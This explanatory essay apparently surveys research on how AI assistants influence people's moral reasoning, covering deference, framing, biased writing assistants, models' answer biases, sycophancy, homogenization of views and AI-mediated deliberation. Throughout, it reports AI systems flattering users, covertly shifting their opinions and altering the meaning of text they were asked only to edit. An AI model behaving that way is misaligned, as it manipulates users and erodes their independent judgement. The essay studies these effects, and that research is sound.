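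In the flagged conversations about values, users nearly always asked the AI for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?". The AI often judged the character of someone in the user's life, such as a partner it called "toxic" or "narcissistic", and often told the user what to do. Users rarely pushed back. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave positive ratings more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training models to earn good ratings might therefore encourage people to hand over their judgement.

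These figures measure the *potential* for harm. The team found no case in the main sample where someone had clearly made a value judgement that wasn't their own. But it could detect this only if the person said so in the same conversation, and people may not realize it until much later, if ever. The classifier was also imprecise. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. And people who use Claude may differ from users of other assistants.

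Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority. In their account, deference is a problem when it leaves people with judgements that conflict with their own deeper values. That standard is hard to apply to a long reflection, because people would still be working out what those values should be.

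### The dispute over moral deference

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that relying on machines for moral judgement could cause *moral deskilling*. People need practice to notice what matters in a situation and work out how general principles apply to it. If they let an adviser do this, they get less practice and their skill fades. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this to losing one's sense of direction by always following satellite navigation. Few people mind losing the ability to read a map if they gain something more useful, but Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, and that people who couldn't act justly without a machine "would be diminished as creatures".

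A second objection is that deference leaves people unable to justify their views. Suppose someone believes that eating meat is wrong only because their ethics professor said so. They may be right, but they can't answer a friend who disagrees, and if they lose faith in the professor, they have no reason left to believe it. This is a serious problem if a long reflection has to produce the lasting consensus that Ord wanted, because a conclusion that most people had accepted on an AI's word might not survive the first good objection.

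People routinely take moral advice from ethics books, sermons and friends. *Rage Against the Authority Machines* accepts this and distinguishes deference from what it calls inspiration. Someone can tell a friend that it is raining, or point to the window so that the friend sees the rain. An AI can likewise point out a consideration that the user then judges for themselves. The AI doesn't have to be sincere or reliable for this to work, because the user isn't taking its word. The paper favours AI advisers that ask questions, and notes that professional Go players improved after studying how AI plays.

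Some philosophers want AI to go further and recommend what to do, based on the user's own values. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) describes proposals for an adviser that would work out what a person's stated values imply in a particular case. The person would defer to the adviser about the implications of their values but not about the values themselves, much as a client decides what to save for and lets a financial planner work out how. This works well when the hard part is gathering information, such as finding out which charity would do the most good, but less well when the person's values conflict. The laptop seller values both the extra $100 and their promise to their uncle, and an adviser that weighs one against the other is making the moral judgement for them.

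Researchers have tested only parts of this dispute. There is good evidence that people shift towards moral advice from AI, and some evidence that many do so without being persuaded by its reasons. But none of these experiments measured whether people's moral skill declined. To do that, researchers could randomly assign people to use an AI moral adviser for several months, then take it away and compare their judgement with that of people who never had one. The hardest part may be finding a measure of good moral judgement that both sides accept.

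The claim about justification would be easier to test. Researchers could ask people to defend their new judgement against an objection, and compare those who had read good reasons with those who had read a bare recommendation. If both groups did equally well, people would probably be supplying their own reasons, and there would be less cause for concern. The claim that advice enriches moral thinking has slightly more support, since participants who read good reasons were more likely to say that the advice raised points they hadn't considered. But nobody checked whether they used those points in later decisions.

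The two dangers may also depend on how long reflection lasts. Skills usually take time to fade, so deskilling seems less likely if reflection ends within months than if several generations grow up with AI advisers. Deference is the greater risk in a short reflection, because people with little time have more reason to accept any answer that seems good enough.

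## How wording, order and the choice of options steer a conclusion

Choosing which arguments a person sees is only one way for an assistant to steer a moral conclusion without giving advice. Suppose someone asks a model to help them think about whether to eat meat, but not to tell them the answer. The model still has to word the question, choose and order the considerations, summarize each side, propose options, and perhaps draft a statement of what the person has decided. At each of these points, it could defend more than one presentation:

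| What the model does | One presentation | Another presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Words the question | Is it wrong to kill animals for food we don't need? | Is it wrong to eat what most families have always eaten? |
| Picks and orders considerations | Animal suffering, then climate, then tradition | Nutrition, then farmers' livelihoods, then animal suffering |
| Summarizes the sides | Critics object to suffering, and defenders value taste and custom | Critics give animals' interests great weight, and defenders think good farms give animals good lives |
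| Proposes options | Stop eating meat, or carry on | Carry on, eat less, buy from better farms, or stop |
| Drafts a statement | "I think eating meat is wrong, though I may not stop at once." | "I still eat meat, though I have serious doubts about it." |

Nothing in either column is false. But someone with mild doubts about eating meat would probably carry on as before if the only alternative were to stop completely, and might eat less if the list included that option. The same person could honestly sign either statement, though friends who read the first would expect them to give up meat.

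Two versions at each of five places in a conversation make 32 possible conversations. If each choice moved the person 2 points in the same direction, and the effects added up, the total shift would be 10 points. Models in the British experiments shifted people about as much by openly arguing for a policy, but here the person would have no argument to push back against.

### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

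Researchers have tested drafting more thoroughly than the other four points. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant's bias affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

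Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in March 2026 with more divisive issues, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with over 2,500 participants. When someone typed "In my view", for example, the assistant might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who didn't.

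Most users didn't notice the bias, and about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. The researchers tried warning people about the bias before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Even people who accepted none of the suggested text changed their views, although they were presumably among the more resistant users. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people ready-written arguments.

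For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session with an AI assistant. Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often while the person was still working out what to say. Many participants then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of asking themselves what they thought. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Others argued against suggestions they disliked, so they still wrote about the topics the assistant had raised. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

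Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The critical assistant often suggested text about addiction, bullying and loneliness, the positive one often suggested text about global connections, and people's posts leaned the same way. Within a session, some of this match could come from the person influencing the assistant, which based its suggestions on what they had already typed. But the groups differed only in which assistant they had, so the difference between their posts does show the assistant's influence. Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the saved time judging its suggestions.

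However, writers don't always follow the model. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports that earlier findings are mixed on whether bias carries over into co-written text. In one experiment it cites, people's stories stayed stereotyped even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype.

### Drafts from ordinary assistants

Researchers made the assistants in these experiments lean one way, but ordinary assistants can also change what a person seems to think. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then drafted another paragraph from each person's rating, notes or full text, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants left the draft unchanged 77% of the time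 and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

Readers who didn't know which paragraphs AI had drafted judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when the writers had used AI. Some of this difference could be a correction, since a clumsy paragraph can make a confident person sound unsure. But most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, and telling a new group about this tendency did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred AI drafts.

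Röttger and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by about half by having the model write several drafts and using trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. But writers then preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so developers who want popular products have little reason to use this method. The problem also affects groups, because readers found AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive than human ones, and the advantage was largest where the AI had changed the impression most.

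In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the other direction. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who let a model write much of the text were nearly 70% more likely to be neutral. These people had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. But the two results could both be right, because a model given someone's position may overstate it, while a model given none may avoid taking sides. Someone mildly opposed to eating meat might then end up with a firm condemnation of it, and someone undecided with a balanced essay.

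Even small edits can change a conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked only to fix the grammar, a Claude Haiku model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

### How models' own moral answers change with the wording

The person's wording affects the model too. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder showed in 2025 that models have a stronger bias towards inaction than people do. They also found that when models were asked separately whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, they too often gave the same answer, such as "no", to both questions.

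Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models for a preference for inaction, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could euthanize a badly injured deer, and either waits for your instruction or will go ahead unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?" leaves the deer suffering in the first case and lets it die in the second. Someone could ask about meat in the same two ways, either whether a canteen manager should stop serving it or whether the manager should stop a planned switch to vegetarian food.

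Eight of the models chose inaction in both versions 30% of the time on average, with a range from 6% to 55%. The other five, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%. These rates are higher than they would be for a typical dilemma, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. They also tried four instructions that might have made the eight models more consistent:

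| Instruction | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

A careful person might try the last two, but they made the models less consistent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that answers first may then use its reasoning to justify that answer. Thinking before answering helped, but it replaced some of the excess inaction with excess action.

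Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, with over 1.3 million questions. A model's "yes" can reflect a judgement, a bias towards the word "yes", or a bias towards whichever option comes first. Huang separated these by varying the wording, order and labels independently, and measured each bias on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off, had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased in the ordinary yes/no test, but when the options were labelled A and B, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever one affirmed the statement in the question. All ten models showed at least one bias, and extra reasoning reduced some biases but not others.

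The biases were largest on closely balanced questions. Huang models the chance that a model endorses an action as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *θ* is the model's underlying view from −1 to 1, *m* is the push from the presentation, and *s* is how gradually its answers change as its view changes. The sign before *m* depends on which way the presentation pushes. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model has no preference (*θ* = 0), it endorses the action 73% of the time under one presentation and 27% under the other. If it strongly favours the action (*θ* = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. A model could therefore seem reliable on easy moral questions and still depend heavily on presentation when someone asks it to choose between totalism and a critical-level view.

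Huang found that models' free-text decisions agreed well with their ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). Much of the yes/no bias seems to come from forcing a model to choose a word or label, and people seeking moral help don't have to restrict its answers this way. But the stories stayed the same, so this doesn't show that models would be consistent if a user described the situation differently.

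### When the assistant adopts the user's frame

An assistant could avoid imposing its own frame by accepting the user's. If someone asked whether it was natural to eat meat, the assistant might talk about human evolution and never mention farms. This can turn into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, which may entrench what the person already thought.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that most farms treat animals well, and asks a model for examples. If examples of good farms are three times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false, three independent examples multiply the odds by 27 and raise the person's confidence to 96%. But if the model picked good farms because the person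 seemed to expect them, the examples would have turned up whether or not the claim was true, so they are no evidence for it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle. They showed 557 participants the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. When the sequences came from a random list instead, 29.5% of people found the rule. With GPT-5.1 behaving as normal, only 5.9% did, about the same as when it was instructed to confirm their guesses. The normal version also raised people's confidence about as much as the instructed version did.

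*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides more direct evidence from moral disagreements between people. It reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a model. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and thought it less biased.

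That comparison was with a less agreeable AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with no AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked with a model, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked with the model than if they hadn't used AI. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. A deliberately more sycophantic model had a weaker effect but didn't push people further apart. The results for moral and other decisions did not clearly differ.

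This result is good evidence against the simplest fear about sycophancy. The advice in this experiment was slanted but still included opposing arguments and facts, whereas in the number puzzle the model's examples were the only new information. People may also discount flattery once they expect it, which would fit the finding that frequent AI users' views moved closer together than other people's did.

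Talking with the model made participants more confident in their decisions. Their accuracy also improved on questions with a correct answer, so some of that confidence was justified, but nobody could check this for questions without one. Moving closer to each other's views isn't proof of better judgement either. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that a change on a rating scale may reflect real reconsideration, but also deference or fatigue.

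### What a fair presentation would require

There is no unframed way to ask about meat, and friends and teachers frame questions too, so influencing someone through presentation can't be wrong in itself. But some presentations are fairer than others. A reasonable standard is that people on each side would accept the summary of their own view, and that the options include the positions people hold. Models may often fall short of this. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that minority views are often underrepresented both in training data and in the summaries that models write. A summary of the debate about meat could easily leave out people who object to farming but not to hunting.

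Another approach is to try several presentations and see whether the answer stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people are deliberating about meat. Half get the question and considerations from the left column of the table above, and half get those from the right. If 62% of the first group and 48% of the second conclude that eating meat is wrong, the 14-point gap is more important than the 55% average, because the choice between two defensible presentations could decide which side has a majority. Using separate groups also prevents people from repeating their first answer to seem consistent.

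The test works best for changes that should make no difference, such as the order of two options. Its results are harder to interpret when one version includes a consideration that the other leaves out, because a good new reason should change people's minds. People may also disagree about which changes matter. Lee and colleagues take a side on an old moral question when they count "no" to both deer questions as a bias. Someone might sincerely believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one, or that they shouldn't interfere with a friend's decision.

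If people favor totalism under one defensible presentation of the question and a critical-level view under another, they haven't settled it, however confident they feel, and they have good reason to postpone any irreversible decision that depends on it. Agreement across presentations is less informative, because nearly everyone may share the same mistake and so agree on a wrong answer.

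## Why many people's conclusions may become alike

When nearly everyone shares a moral mistake, it usually takes a few dissenters to expose it, as the early opponents of slavery did. AI-assisted reflection could leave fewer dissenters, because millions of people would consult a handful of models that may give similar answers. The result would be *homogenization*, a loss of variety in what different people write, think or conclude, which could happen even if every conversation were honest.

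### A simple model of shrinking variety

This model is an illustration, not an estimate. Let *x* be a person's view on a moral question, from 0 to 100, and let *m* be the AI's view. Each conversation moves the person a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI, so their new view is

(1 − *a*)*x* + *am*.

If *a* is 0.1 and the AI's view is 40, someone at 80 moves to 76 and someone at 20 moves to 22, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 54. Every other pair of people also ends up 10% closer, so the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, falls by 10% each round. After ten rounds it is about 35% of what it was.

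Strong dissent disappears much faster. Suppose views follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about one person in 44 is above 80. After ten rounds the standard deviation is 7, and only about one person in 200 million is above 80. The average is still 40, so a poll reporting only averages would show no change.

Now suppose there are many assistants, whose views average 40 with a standard deviation of 5. If each person keeps to one assistant, their views gradually approach that assistant's, and the spread among people settles at 5, the same as among the assistants. Switching between assistants makes people more alike. If everyone picks an assistant at random for each conversation, each person hears a wider range of views, but everyone hears the same range, so they all drift towards the assistants' average and the spread settles at about 1.

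Real people wouldn't move by the same fraction every time, and they also have new experiences and argue with their friends. If these influences add random changes with a standard deviation of 5 points between conversations, the spread under a single shared assistant settles at about 11 points instead of vanishing. How much variety is lost therefore depends on how similar the assistants are, how strongly they persuade people, and what else influences those people.

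### How similar the models' answers are

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from creative and everyday requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

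Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, but they are a poor comparison for these scores because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some of the similarity is therefore real, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

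Jiang and colleagues also didn't collect human answers to the same requests, so their results can't show whether the models' answers are less varied than people's would be. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them. If that keeps happening, it will become harder to find out how varied people's thinking would be without AI.

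Telling models to avoid clichés or to choose something other than the obvious metaphor reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. It didn't reliably increase the number of different ideas. Even if models all choose the same metaphors, they might still disagree about ethics.

### Whether people's writing and opinions converge

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, summarize earlier research in which stories written with ideas from AI resembled one another more than stories written without them. They also cite evidence that AI assistance pulls non-Western users' writing towards Western conventions. But people can express different opinions in similar prose, so similar writing doesn't establish that they think alike.

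Rahman and colleagues measured values and advice directly in their own experiment. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Before writing one piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them reason without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text in which AI had restated the considerations.

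All three models shifted people's priorities towards personal goals such as achievement and away from social ones. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed text, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. However, the researchers did not detect that people's values or advice had become more alike. This is possible because if everyone moves 5 points in the same direction, the average changes but the spread doesn't. People's advice also echoed their own conversations, which may have helped preserve variety.

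The experiment could easily have missed a small loss of variety. In the simple model, one conversation reduces the spread by 10%. With 50 people per group, an estimate of the spread is typically off by about that much through chance alone. The comparison group's advice may also have become more alike, because everyone in it with the same dilemma had read the same AI text.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a larger experiment, also found no narrowing of opinions. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the policy conversations, though the difference from the travel conversations could be due to chance. In earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, where random samples of citizens read balanced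 material and discussed it, the standard deviation fell by 0.13. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the AI conversations did not.

The six AI models, each from a different company, influenced opinions in much the same way. This supports the simple model's assumption that assistants are similar, but people's views did not converge as that model predicts. Conlon and Schwardmann found some convergence, since people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking with AI. The results may differ because of the questions or the AI models used, but there are too few studies to tell.

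Opinions also narrow somewhat without AI or deliberation. In one set of results in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), the variance of opinions fell on 40 of 44 questions among people who had deliberated. It also fell in the control group, by about 6% on average, and rose there on only one question. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake this ordinary narrowing for the influence of AI.

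AI may also broaden how each person thinks without changing how much people agree. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a small pilot, found that people required to use AI examined an ethical dilemma from more perspectives than people for whom it was optional or forbidden. All three groups reached broadly similar judgements. A follow-up study could usefully check whether the AI users all added the same few perspectives.

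### When models learn from the people they influence

So far the AI's view *m* has stayed fixed, but developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer. Suppose that after each round the AI adopts the average view of its users. The average then stays the same, while everyone's views move toward it. If people started with an average of 40, they would all end up near 40 without learning anything new, and the AI's agreement would look like evidence that 40 was right.

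*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) shows mathematically how a feedback loop between people and an AI could make people confident of something false. In its model, people gather their own evidence about an unknown quantity, tell an AI what they believe, and then hear its summary of everyone's beliefs. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count some evidence twice. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs and repeats them to everyone.

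Let *N* be the number of people plus the one AI, *λ*₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence at face value. The group settles on a false answer if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1.

Below this threshold, new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth, but above it, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them. A group of 100 people crosses the threshold once both weights exceed 0.1, and a group of a million crosses it once both exceed 0.001. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a large group won't necessarily cross the threshold. The result also depends on nobody noticing the double counting and correcting for it.

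Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop. In their simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people and repeatedly consulted another copy, which summarized their beliefs. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes another simulation, in which a model told to be neutral pulled groups away from extreme views. Simulations like these may reveal more about how readily models agree with each other than about how people would behave.

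Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in people's messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. After each of the three model updates they could examine, variety began to fall faster or switched from rising to falling. When they followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

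The researchers call this early evidence and aren't sure what caused the drops. An update might change what people find a model useful for, and so what they ask about. The measure also covers the ideas people bring up, not what they conclude, so a million people could all ask about eating meat and still disagree about the answer.

If the loop operates, agreement becomes weaker evidence. Suppose five assistants each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is about 99%. If they all learned the same mistakes, the chance is still 70%. Enríquez and colleagues describe how people tend to treat related sources as independent, which makes them overconfident. Someone who checks one assistant's moral advice against four others could easily make this mistake.

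### An AI that drafts common ground

Some systems try to bring people together on purpose. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. A discussion of one question took about 15 minutes:

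1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election.
3. People ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements. People ranked these too, and then chose between the original winner and the best revision.

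People preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, so professionals might have done better. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average after AI mediation. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 23% to 39%.

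The agreement score did not rise when people only read each other's opinions, so the mediation itself seems to matter. But the mediator may not have to be an AI, since views also converged in discussions where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's.

On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 0.29. After people criticised the statements, its weight rose to 0.36. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A system can therefore give dissenters more weight in its statements than their share of the group, while their number shrinks.

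The researchers also ran a citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and views shifted similarly on several other questions. Separate groups may have found the same reasons persuasive, but they also had the same AI mediator. The researchers found no sign that people moved toward whichever side the statements favored. This makes a simple bias less likely, though the AI could still have influenced people through the reasons it emphasized.

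Minority views could be easier to lose in larger groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that seeking approval from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. This would make the process easier to check. But if one person in ten holds some view, a typical table has only one such person. If every table's statement omits that person's view, a view held by 100 people is lost before the second stage.

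Ordinary AI summaries already have a related problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own opinion a minority view.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than the Habermas Machine by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and write. This would let far more people take part, but they would do less of the thinking themselves. If the same model acted as every representative, its tendencies could affect every side of the debate.

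*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not want deliberation organized around it. The Habermas Machine's developers reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but a long reflection would also need people to keep holding and developing the minority views.

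### Telling shared reasons from a shared model

Convergence is often good. If AI persuaded everyone to give up false conspiracy theories, opinions would become less varied and people would be better informed. Hardly anyone regrets that most people now agree slavery is wrong, and Ord wanted the long reflection to end in a lasting consensus. The danger is that people might agree on a view before anyone has properly tested the reasons for it, which is more likely if the reflection lasts only months.

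Models that adapt to their users may also keep people's opinions apart. Suppose an assistant takes a position halfway between its own view and the user's. It then moves the user half as far each round, and about 60% of the original spread in opinion remains after ten rounds instead of 35%. If it exaggerates the user's view, opinions move further apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why opinions didn't converge in their experiment, but they didn't test this. Differences that persist because nobody's views are challenged do little to expose mistakes. Qiu and colleagues add that personalization could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, each of which could still lock in a false belief.

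People have long shared schools, newspapers and scriptures, and plenty of moral disagreement has survived. Fears about earlier technology are another reason for caution in predicting that AI will make people's conclusions alike. Researchers have studied for years whether recommendation systems trap people in echo chambers, and Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews still haven't reached a definite conclusion. But people who read the same newspaper can usually tell where their shared opinion came from, while two people who have had separate, differently worded conversations with the same model may think they reached theirs independently.

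An experiment could help to show whether people are converging on reasons or on an assistant's leaning. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two assistants, one leaning towards 30 on some moral question and the other towards 70. Both assistants would have access to the same arguments and evidence. After ten conversations the groups would swap assistants and have ten more. If everyone starts at 50 and *a* is 0.1, the simple model gives the figures in the second row below. The 62 in the first row is just an example of where good reasons might lead.

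| What people converge on | After ten conversations | After swapping and ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Both groups at 62 | Both groups at 62 |
| Their assistant's view | 37 and 63 | 58 and 42 |

Real results would probably fall in between, and the distance between the groups would measure how much the choice of assistant mattered. The researchers would have to give the assistants different leanings, because two commercial models might already lean the same way. They should also include a group that discusses the same arguments without AI. If that group reached different conclusions from the other two, the assistants might share a bias that swapping them could not reveal.

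## How long the changes last and whether they occur in ordinary use

Most of the effects described so far come from studies that paid people to talk with a model and collected their ratings minutes later. If the changes fade, or rarely happen when people use AI for their own purposes, AI persuasion may be a smaller danger to moral deliberation than these studies suggest. Evidence from the autumn of 2026 supports both possibilities.

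### What remains after several months

In September 2026, the researchers who had compared AI with debaters and canvassers contacted their participants again. The current version of their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), includes new ratings that 2,782 people gave five to ten months after their conversations about policy.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
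|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The human persuaders' remaining effect could be due to chance. The AI's remaining effect probably wasn't, but it was only about a seventh of the original effect. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

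The researchers hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, and some participants didn't return. But people who had talked with AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked with humans, so the comparison between the two groups is probably fair. A small effect remained, which makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

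This looks very different from the result of the experiment on conspiracy theories, where the change hadn't measurably faded after two months. One reason is that the follow-up was shorter, and nobody has reported what those participants believed after ten months. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect of debunking antisemitic theories fell by about half within a month.

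How long a change lasts may also depend on the kind of belief. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false has a reason that doesn't go out of date, and most other sources will agree with it. An opinion about a policy depends on weighing many considerations, and people keep hearing new arguments from both sides. The changes in the conspiracy experiment may also have lasted because the model answered the evidence each person gave for their belief. These explanations are guesses until someone tests both kinds of belief with the same model and the same follow-up intervals.

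Changes in moral views could last or fade. A person who turns against factory farming after learning how pigs live may keep that view because they remember what they learned, but a person who accepts totalism because of a clever thought experiment may drop it when they remember what else it implies.

The experiments on moral views followed people for only two weeks. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the group that had talked with the rule-based model lost a measurable part of its change in that time, while the utilitarian group did not. Teng and colleagues retested 47 of their 53 participants. Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, the average rating of immorality was 4.4 straight after the conversation and 4.7 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings could be due to chance. It is still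 unknown whether such changes last for months.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

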